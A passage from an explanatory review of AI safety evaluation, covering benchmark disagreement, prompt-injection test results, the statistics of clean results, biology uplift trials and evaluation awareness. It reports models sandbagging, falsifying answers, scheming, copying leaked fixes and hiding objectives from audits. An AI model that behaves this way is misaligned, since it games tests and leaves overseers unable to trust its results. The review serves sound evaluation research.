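The comparison also uses less data than it appears to. One model, Llama 4 Maverick, couldn't complete AgentHarm because the provider limited the number of requests, so the calculation of W uses eleven models. Ten of those had no unsafe results on InjecAgent and the other had one in 50, so InjecAgent adds almost no information about how the models rank. If tied models share a rank, the published percentages give a W of about 0.15, or 0.19 with the usual correction for ties. Both are higher than the reported figure, but still no more than chance would produce.

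With eleven models and four benchmarks, W has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.28 between pairs of benchmarks. The experiment could therefore easily miss a weak general tendency for some models to be safer than others.

The results for AgentDojo and InjecAgent are harder to explain. Both test resistance to hidden instructions, so they should agree at least roughly, but three leading models failed every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues argue that the 100% figures show real vulnerability, because the models ranked similarly across AgentDojo's different workplaces, such as banking and travel. But an error in the set-up or scoring that affected all the workplaces would also produce a consistent ranking. There is no direct evidence of such an error, but the conclusion is sensitive to the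 AgentDojo scores. If they ran in the opposite direction, W would be about 0.56 and statistically significant. Reading a sample of the transcripts would show whether the failures were real.

#### A larger group of models

Wang and colleagues compared three of their benchmarks on 18 models, and the rankings again differed. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest model on AgentHarm, but on R-Judge it labeled only 4% of the harmless records as safe. Lack of skill may partly explain its good AgentHarm result, because their score for that benchmark depends on how much of a harmful task an agent completes. An agent that tries and fails can therefore score as well as one that refuses.

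Correlations from a small group of models can also be misleading. Across seven models, AgentHarm scores and specificity on R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and recognising harmless ones. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. Even with the larger group, leaving out a single developer's models moved the correlation to anywhere between −0.22 and 0.39.

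Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test after adjusting for capability. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation supports AgentHarm as a measure of that property. However, the uncertainty range is 0.17 to 0.97, so the strength of the agreement is very uncertain.

After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found no link between any of the three safety scores and success at ordinary customer-service tasks. The experiment could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.62, so it could have missed weaker ones. The result therefore doesn't prove that the benchmarks measure something other than skill, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that it does.

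### The same model under different conditions

A score depends on the instructions, the software and the company that runs the model, as well as on the model itself, but all these comparisons attribute it to the model alone. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* measures several of these effects, using capability tests.

#### Prompts, scaffolds and providers

Epoch AI compared four software packages that run GPQA and found that they word the instructions differently and use different temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's replies are). When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one of OpenAI's open models, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. But the test set has only 198 questions, and scores varied about as much between runs with identical settings, so the prompt may have had no effect.

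The scaffold matters more. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, switching only the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

According to Epoch AI, a single standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but estimating the best a model can do requires the leading product. Safety evaluators face the same choice of scaffold when they move from testing one model's dangerous capabilities to comparing the propensities of two models.

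The largest differences came from providers, the companies that run a model on their computers and sell access to it. The open model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA through some providers and below 40% through others, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some providers cut replies short, returned empty ones or refused requests that came too quickly. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and marked those that still failed as wrong. It doesn't do this for the results it normally publishes, so the gap shows how much errors can lower scores if nobody removes them.

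Flaws in the test environment can also distort results. A coding model called IQuest-Coder beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench, but its test environment contained the later history of each program, and the model had copied the repairs from it.

#### What happens to a safety score

An unreliable provider could make a model look both less able and safer than it is. A missing reply lowers a capability score but can raise a safety score, because a grader that looks for harmful content will find none in an empty reply to a request for a poison recipe.

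Safety tests suffer from missing or unusable replies. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on InjecAgent, the share of valid replies ranged from 38.7% to 100%, depending on the model. They scored only the valid replies, then recalculated the results twice, counting every invalid reply first as safe and then as a successful attack. If attacks succeeded in 20% of the valid replies from the model with the fewest, its overall attack rate could be anywhere from 8% to 69%, a range that a table reporting only "20%" would not show.

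Li and colleagues collect several examples of safety results that changed with the set-up:

- Removing one tool reduced the rate of scheming in one experiment from 59% to 3%.
- Stronger wording in the hidden instructions raised the success rate of InjecAgent's attacks on GPT-4 from 24% to 47%.
- Refusal rates shifted by 30% to 70% in conversations of more than 100,000 tokens.

These score changes are larger than Epoch AI's scaffold effects, but they aren't all measurement errors. Some reflect a different situation, since an agent without a certain tool has fewer opportunities to scheme and a stronger attack is a harder test. But reordering multiple-choice answers shouldn't change a measure of safety. Evaluators need to know which kind of change produced a difference in scores before calling a benchmark unreliable.

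Similar choices also affected the check of twelve models. Li and colleagues used InjecAgent's stronger attacks because the ordinary ones almost never worked, but most of the models still tied at zero. They used GPT-5.4 to judge AgentHarm, where it was also one of the two models with the lowest unsafe score.

Epoch AI checked capability tests by changing one condition and keeping everything else the same, but safety tests have had much less of this routine checking. Li and colleagues recommend at least five rewordings of each test case, repeated runs, and margins of error. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark, so part of the disagreement they found could be variation between runs.

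## What a clean test result cannot prove

Breaking into a simulated company network proves that a model can do so, and one recorded lie proves that a model sometimes lies. A clean result is weaker evidence, because a model that fails to break in may have an ability its testers didn't elicit, and a model that gives a thousand honest answers may still lie in other situations. Developers nevertheless depend on clean results, because claiming that a model is safe to release mostly means claiming that it lacks dangerous abilities and behaviours.

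### When a search finds nothing

Poor performance on a test doesn't set an upper limit on a model's abilities, as an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) shows. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one common type of software flaw. When another project, Naptime, gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. A rule against releasing models that exploit more than 50% of these flaws would have passed the model before the new scaffold and blocked it afterwards.

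Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could rule out some kinds of misuse. If testers are better than any likely attacker at drawing out dangerous abilities, their failure is good evidence that attackers would fail too. Testers can have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. But they lose these advantages if someone steals the model's weights, and they may not have any advantage over a well-funded government to begin with. The argument also doesn't cover a misaligned model acting for itself, which might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit.

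A search that finds no bad behaviour may have missed it. AISI found no sabotage of safety research in three Claude models, but it cautions that its method might not catch a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a benchmark of behaviour under pressure, models scored close to the maximum for avoiding sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The paper leaves open whether the models really behave that well or the scenarios need more work.

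A search can also miss cases because it doesn't cover all the relevant material. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. A fourth case was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed.

### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose that a model fails on a fraction p of requests of a certain kind. If the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without a single failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that a clean run leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

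(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 1,000 test trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3% at 95% confidence. This follows from the rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials. A rate of 0.3% would still allow up to 3,000 failures in a million comparable uses. The true number may be zero, but 1,000 trials are too few to rule out a few thousand.

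Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how often a model with a known failure rate would pass a test without any failures:

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

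AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests would therefore probably get a perfect score on any of these tests, but it would fail about 100 times in a million uses.

#### Prompts that resemble each other

The formula assumes that each trial adds new information. Benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template, so a model that handles the first prompt safely will probably handle the others safely too. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect:

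design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If 1,000 prompts come in groups of 25 and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the test provides about as much information as 294 independent prompts. The upper bound then rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is approximate and recommends modeling the grouping statistically where it matters.

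Sampling several replies to each prompt can also leave the rate of bad replies unknown. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model, stated that four of 328 test prompts had produced at least one reply worse than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report didn't give the number of bad replies. Kaur points out that the share of replies that are bad matters to users but can't be calculated from the published figures.

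### How far a clean result should move an opinion

An upper bound says which failure rates remain plausible. A decision-maker may also want to know how much more confident to be after a clean result. Kaur answers this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses:

Λ = chance of the result if the risk is elevated / chance of the result if the risk is acceptable

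The new odds of elevated risk are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. If Λ is 1, the result is not evidence either way, and the further Λ falls below 1, the more reassuring the result is.

A clean run of a given length is weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rarer. Suppose "elevated" means a failure rate of 1% and "acceptable" means 0.5%. For a clean run of 520 prompts, the likelihood ratio is Λ = (0.99/0.995)^520, or about 0.07. Someone who started at 50% for elevated risk should now put it at 7%. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, and the same person should only drop to about 43%.

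Kaur turns this into a pair of theorems. To reduce the odds of elevated risk to a fraction τ of what they were, a clean test needs about this many independent trials:

n ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

Here p is the elevated failure rate, and r is the acceptable rate divided by p, which is 0.5 in the examples above. A clean test can provide the required evidence if the harm is common enough for n trials to be feasible (the first theorem), but not if it is rarer than that (the second). With a limit of 100,000 trials, a clean test cannot even halve the odds that the rate is elevated if the elevated rate is below about one in 72,000 requests. Comparing the elevated rate with zero instead of with half that rate would not help much, because it only halves the number of trials needed.

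Kaur says the mathematics is old, and the second theorem covers only passive tests with independent trials and a fixed scoring rule. A stricter judge that also counts near-misses would raise p and could make a rare harm detectable. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is too rare to test for, since nobody has reliable figures for how often such failures occur.

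Kaur concludes that, at a failure rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful reply. Both results favour the acceptable failure rate over the elevated one, because a model at the elevated rate would produce about five harmful replies on average and a model at the acceptable rate between two and three. The comparison therefore doesn't show that good results count for more than bad ones. If the question is whether the model can produce a harmful reply at all, one that testers can reproduce is enough to answer it.

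#### Skilled red teams

A good red team can make a huge sample unnecessary. Suppose a team would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. Its failure is then one-ninth as likely with a dangerous model as with an acceptable one (Λ = 0.1/0.9). For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 requests, a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide as much evidence.

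A team that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones is much less useful. It would fail against 10% of the dangerous models and 15% of the acceptable ones, so a failed attack gives a Λ of only two-thirds. Both teams could advertise a 90% success rate, so readers need a team's success rates against both kinds of model to interpret a failed attack.

They also need to count the trials correctly. If an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would require someone else to start afresh.

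### When a test doesn't resemble use

All these calculations apply only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a scale of textual similarity, prompts within the benchmarks scored about 0.18 against each other but less than 0.06 against the real messages. This is unsurprising, since the benchmarks test deliberate misuse and most people aren't trying to misuse anything. The benchmarks might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur found no large public collection of those to compare them with.

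Without some link between test conditions and real use, even a million clean trials put no limit on how often a model might fail in use. For example, a test of single questions would miss a model that fails only in very long conversations. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) argue generally against inferring alignment in use from tests of the model alone. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sheahan (2026) accepts that some failures will appear only when a model receives the full range of real requests, and describes how to find them from users' reactions.

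Test prompts can differ from real ones in subject or length, and testers can reduce this mismatch by collecting better prompts. It is harder to deal with a model that changes its behaviour because it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Such a model might behave better than usual, or worse if it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, to hide an ability. In each case, the result wouldn't represent how the model acts in use, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't help.

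### Can models tell when they are in a test?

*EvalDetectBench* (Xinning Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After reading each one, a model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about the transcript's origin. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one sometimes did little better than chance for another. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

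The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting would score 1. Among each company's models, the newest scored highest.

Some of this success may come from the mix of transcripts in the collection. The tests included many short factual questions and the real conversations included many coding sessions, so a model could beat chance by telling these apart. The researchers also found that 11.25% of the variation in scores for real transcripts depended on which model had written them. Ideally none would, so they adjusted the scores to reduce the effect. Their method also measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers the question unprompted.

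Smaller open models are worse at recognizing when they are being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), 24 of 37 runs beat chance, and the best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier work. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size raised it by about 0.07.

#### Recognition without a word

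Testers often look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models using probes, which read a model's internal activations. In every model, a probe on at least one layer separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts gave no sign of awareness.

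The probe's score for a prompt was also only weakly correlated with whether the model would mention being tested, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. The probes may not have isolated awareness, since real conversations and test questions also differ in style. Picking the best layer also inflates the result. But some models mentioned tests more often when the researchers pushed the models' activations towards the "test" side, so the signal seems to be somewhat connected to awareness.

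### Awareness during the training of o3

Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes remarked that it was being tested, and that these remarks affected how often it misbehaved. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces the origin of such remarks by examining an experimental part of o3's training. During that part, the model was rewarded for succeeding at tasks that required skill and had not yet had any safety training.

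Researchers ran alignment tests on versions of the model from different points in this stretch of training. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of its training tasks had been alignment tests. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero, so the model hadn't simply started calling every test an alignment test.

Metagaming, the researchers' term for broader reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the work, rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, which also appeared in a scenario where reasoning length hardly changed.

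More awareness didn't reliably mean better behaviour. In one scenario, the model completed a survey about its attitude to power and then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers. It reasoned more and more about who might be checking, but falsified its answers about as often at the end as at the start.

#### A test in which sandbagging paid

In another scenario, which measured sandbagging directly, the model took a question-and-answer test after learning that a high score would prevent its release. It misbehaved in 1.7% of runs at the end of the experimental stretch and in 10.8% by the time o3 was ready for release. Over the same period, the share of runs with metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. In a control version, where a low score would prevent release, the model's reasoning about being in a test did not increase significantly during the experimental stretch. Its awareness of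 being tested therefore seems to depend partly on what it stands to lose.

Training had the opposite effect in a scenario about falsifying records. Between the end of the experimental stretch and release, misconduct fell from 95.2% of runs to 0.7%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. The researchers are still working on a way to tell these explanations apart, so it is unclear what even this apparently excellent result means.

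Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of ChatGPT turns in another sample. The two rates come from different models, so they aren't comparable, and neither includes reasoning the models didn't write down.

### What the system cards report

Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model's spoken awareness of tests rose from 20% to 80% over its training, according to Xinning Li and colleagues. A few weeks later, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, which involved blackmail and other extreme acts. The company explained, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that the model had often recognised the scenarios as tests and that it didn't trust the results to represent real situations. An outside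 evaluator declined to give any assessment of another model's alignment because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested, according to Heidari and colleagues.

The cards from 2026 show that the problem has continued. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading, which the model did not always put into words.

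Some conclusions in these cards rest on comparisons with earlier models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 noted that the company had found very low alignment risk in Claude Fable 5, an earlier and more capable model, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying properties. Such a comparison can be no more reliable than the earlier rating. By September, in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low. It attributed its greater uncertainty to incidents during cybersecurity tests.

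### Does awareness change the results?

A model can notice that it is being tested without changing its behavior, so a high rate of awareness doesn't by itself invalidate a result. To check whether awareness affects behavior, researchers can suppress the internal signals associated with it and run the test again. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of such an experiment. With the signals suppressed, the model cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions and misuse, while most other results barely changed.

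Anthropic saw two possible explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or checking whether it is in a test may be part of how it detects misuse, in which case it would also be cautious with a real criminal. The experiment couldn't distinguish between them, because suppressing the signals would remove the caution in either case.

The evidence from other models is also mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. But an obvious hazard could make a scenario look more like a test and also make the model more likely to refuse, which would produce the same gap even if awareness of a test had no effect. In one episode, the model guessed that refusing might be the correct response to a test,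 but still followed the operator's instruction to pour a liquid. *SayDo* concludes that awareness doesn't seem to influence outcomes systematically.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers inserted or removed remarks about testing in a model's reasoning. Schoen and others found that this changed how often models took covert actions, while Knecht and others found small effects at most on the answers of open models. Researchers therefore have to measure how much awareness of testing distorts results for each model, since a correction measured on one model could be badly wrong for another.

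### The detection rate of an assessment

In July 2026, Alexa Pan wrote about the detection rate of an alignment assessment, the chance that it would catch a misaligned model. This corresponds to the success rate of Kaur's red team against dangerous models. Evaluators can use it to turn a clean result into a probability that the model is misaligned.

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 50 (5%) are misaligned. An assessment with a detection rate of 60% and no false alarms catches 30 of them. The other 20 pass, along with the 950 sound models, so 20 of the 970 models that pass are misaligned, or about 2.1%. In general, if the detection rate is d:

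chance of misalignment after a clean result = prior × (1 − d) / (prior × (1 − d) + 1 − prior)

| Detection rate | Chance of misalignment after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 60% | 2.1% |
| 95% | 0.3% |

The prior (the estimate before the test) matters as much as the detection rate. Someone who starts at 20% would still be at about 9% after the model passes the assessment with the 60% detection rate. People with different priors can therefore accept the same test result and still disagree about releasing the model.

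A second clean assessment helps only if it would catch models that the first one missed. Two independent assessments with detection rates of 60% would lower the 5% chance to 0.8%. If both miss the same models, for instance those that recognise tests, the chance stays at 2.1%, the same as after one assessment. A system card with ten clean assessments that all miss the same models may offer little more evidence than a card with one.

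### Searching for planted faults

To measure how often auditors detect real misaligned models, researchers would need to already know which models are misaligned. They therefore train a fault into a model on purpose and ask auditors to find it. The password-locked models described earlier are one example.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) cite a blind exercise in which several teams searched a model for a hidden objective. The teams with tools for examining the model's internal workings did substantially better than a team without access to the model's data. The detection rate therefore depends on the auditors, their tools and their access. An outside tester who can only send prompts shouldn't assume the same detection rate as a better-equipped team.

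Exercises in which teams look for a planted fault give the most direct evidence about detection rates, but they involve few teams and few faults. If three of four teams found a planted fault, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from 19% to 99%. If the probability of a fault was 5% before testing, the probability after a clean result could then be anywhere from about 4% to less than 0.1%.

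The faults may also be unrepresentative. A fault that researchers add in a short period of training could leave clearer traces than one that develops over months, or it could be narrower and harder to find by chance. Auditors who know a fault exists will keep looking, while those checking an ordinary model may stop after a week. Including some sound models in the exercise would reduce this problem and show how often the auditors raise false alarms, which Kaur considers even harder to measure.

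Evaluation awareness adds another difficulty, because a detection rate measured on a model that doesn't try to hide its fault will be too high for one that does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* addresses part of this problem with a model trained to mark the prompts it takes for tests, without mentioning this in its reasoning. Researchers can check their detection tools against the marker on each prompt.

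Kaur calls a model with a known fault or ability a positive control, and writes that laboratories routinely build these models but almost never publish how often their tests detect the fault or ability. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a clean result means that the tested model has no such fault or ability, or that the test missed it.

### Claims that behaviour may never settle

Seth and Sankarapu argue that for some claims, behavioural tests could have a detection rate of zero. A model that hides an objective whenever it is under test produces the same record as a model that never had one. Kaur's likelihood ratio Λ is then exactly 1, and no number of these tests can change the odds that the model has a hidden objective.

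They apply this only to claims that a hidden property, such as a secret objective or a tendency to deceive, is absent. They accept behavioural tests as enough to show that an ability is present or to set limits on bias. They call a safety claim "fragile" if independent testers can't repeat the check or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim.

Seth and Sankarapu then compare 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents with the access that independent testers usually get. They rank access on five levels, from observing a model's outputs up to full access and beyond. They examine seven of the documents in detail, and each makes at least one claim that testers can't check with the access they usually get. Singapore's testing scheme comes closest to matching that access, because it breaks many of its requirements into specific things that a tester can check.

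This comparison depends on judgement, as the paper acknowledges. A company can often comply with a law by documenting its procedures, so the gap is between what the law seems to presume and what anyone can verify. Only four of the 21 documents were checked against the original legal text.

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) identified 56 safety claims in selected parts of the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. An outsider could test only 29 of them by sending prompts. Most of the other 27 concerned internal behaviour or the developer's own testing process.

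#### How perfect would concealment have to be?

The argument that the two records are identical is valid, but it assumes a model that recognises every relevant test, which current models do not do reliably. Suppose a model recognises a random 80% of tests and misbehaves in 5% of the situations it believes are real. It would fail 1% of tests, and its chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row would be less than one in 10,000.

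The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the model fails to recognise tests at random. If the 20% it fails to recognise are all trivia questions, which give it no reason to misbehave, its record could still be clean. Testers therefore learn most from unrecognised tests in which the model would gain from misbehaving. Average recognition rates such as those in *EvalDetectBench* don't show how many such tests a suite contains.

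Seth and Sankarapu want developers to support claims about hidden properties with evidence from inside the model, though they concede that the methods are immature. They report that probes have caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies at a false alarm rate of 1%, in scenarios that researchers had arranged. These figures have the same limits as the auditing exercises, because in both cases researchers planted the faults to be found. They recommend that, if internal evidence turns out to be unreliable, governments narrow the claims they ask companies to prove.

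### Deciding on bounded evidence

A clean result is still useful evidence. For a harm with a failure rate of around 1%, a clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts reduces the odds of elevated risk more than tenfold under Kaur's assumptions. Kaur objects to critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether, and wants developers to state the upper bound on the failure rate that their test supports instead of reporting that they observed no harm. After 2,100 prompts with no failures, for example, a developer could claim a failure rate below about 0.14% on independent prompts of that kind.

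Whether such a bound is good enough depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Under Kaur's decision rule, a developer should release a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1 to L, where L is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from delaying a safe one. If the prior probability of misalignment is 5%, the odds start at 1 to 19. A clean assessment lowers them to about 1 to 48 if its detection rate is 60%, and to 1 to 380 if its detection rate is 95%.

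A developer who sets L at 30 should therefore wait if there has been no assessment, but can release the model after a clean result from the weaker assessment. At 100, release requires a clean result from the stronger assessment. At 1,000, neither result is enough, and the developer would need other evidence or safeguards that hold even if the model is misaligned.

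## Human trials and incidents: do tests predict what happens?

A test has *predictive validity* if its scores forecast an outcome that people measure later and separately. A university entrance exam has it if applicants with higher marks later do better in their courses. For a safety test, the outcome might be whether criminals get useful help from a model, or whether an agent stays within its task once customers are using it. Researchers can check predictive validity only if they have both scores and outcomes for the same systems, and there is little such data in AI safety.

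The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *evaluation gap* for the difference between what tests before release indicate and how useful or risky a system is in the real world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) highlights three problems that the report discusses: tests cover a narrow range of tasks, models may have seen the questions during training, and test conditions differ from conditions of use. A model that has memorised the questions will do worse in practice than its score suggests, but a model tested without the tools its customers give it may be able to do more.

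Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release also became harder during 2025 because more models could tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Such loopholes mattered a great deal in 2026.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Developers assess biological risk largely with written questions, and by 2025 leading models were beating experts on several such tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those scores mean that a beginner with a chatbot can manage laboratory work that normally takes long training. The study was a randomised controlled trial, in which chance alone decides who gets the help.

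The team, mostly from the research organisation Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, and received safety training but no instruction in the tasks. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

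The main outcome was whether participants completed three tasks that together simulate producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, a type common in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

So few people finished that this result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the rate or cut it by three-quarters. The researchers had planned for rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because the work proved so hard, they calculate that the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

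People with models succeeded at growing cells more often than people without them (68.8% vs. 55.3%). The p-value was 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. It fell to 0.025 among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement. Leaving out people who gave up can bias a trial, because the models may have influenced who stayed, but the two groups lost almost the same number (13 and 12).

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, which also included basic pipetting and a measurement task. They estimate that, for a typical task, people with models succeed about 1.4 times as often as people without. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with no effect, although they estimate an 85.5% probability of some benefit. They ran this analysis because completion rates were low, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered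 in advance.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a positive trend in its summary. People with models did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but these steps are not independent evidence. Nobody can reach the fifth step of a task without completing the first four, so an early lead shows up again at each later step.

#### The contrast with written tasks

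*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison without laboratory work. Participants worked on eight sets of biology problems and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The lowest plausible effect here is therefore almost the same as the highest plausible effect in the laboratory trial.

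Some of the contrast comes from using ratios. When 55.3% of people can grow cells without a model, help can't multiply the success rate by more than 1.8, because the rate can't exceed 100%. A fourfold gain is possible only if at most a quarter of people succeed unaided. The full laboratory sequence met that condition, and for that task the trial rules out a gain as large as fourfold, at least for these models and users.

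In a survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had also overestimated completion rates, predicting 12.0% without models and 27.0% with them. Their prediction was too high even for the unaided group, so part of their mistake was underestimating the difficulty of laboratory work rather than overestimating the usefulness of AI.

One explanation from Hong and colleagues is that experts write the benchmark questions in their own vocabulary. A trained biologist can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, but a beginner may spend a week following the bad answer. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source, probably because a video can show hand movements that are hard to describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, confidence in the models' usefulness fell among people who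 had access to them and rose among those who didn't.

Participants may also have failed to get the best out of the models. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outperformed novices who used them. But using a model more doesn't seem to be enough, since heavy users in the laboratory trial did no better at growing cells than light users.

Neither study measures how well a particular benchmark predicts what people can do with a model's help. To measure that, researchers would have to give each group a different model and see whether the groups with higher-scoring models got more done, but participants in the laboratory trial could switch freely between models. The trial also included no trained biologists, so a benchmark that predicts little about beginners might still predict how much a model helps an expert.

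The models are also old for this field. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last weeks. Six months passed between the final session and publication, and no published laboratory trial seems to have repeated the comparison with models from 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. They also provided the materials and the laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

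*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the two studies the most rigorous attempts yet to assess AI biosecurity risk empirically. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and they either had ten or fewer participants or were short.

### How cheating changed METR's measurement

In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon* on software tasks, the length of task that a model completes half the time, and got three results that differed by a factor of more than 20. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that the length refers to human working time. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person ten hours, but it may finish in minutes.

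Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR's method fits a curve to the results:

P = σ(β(log h − log t))

P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when t = h. The formula comes from item response theory, with the time horizon as the ability and the task's length as its difficulty.

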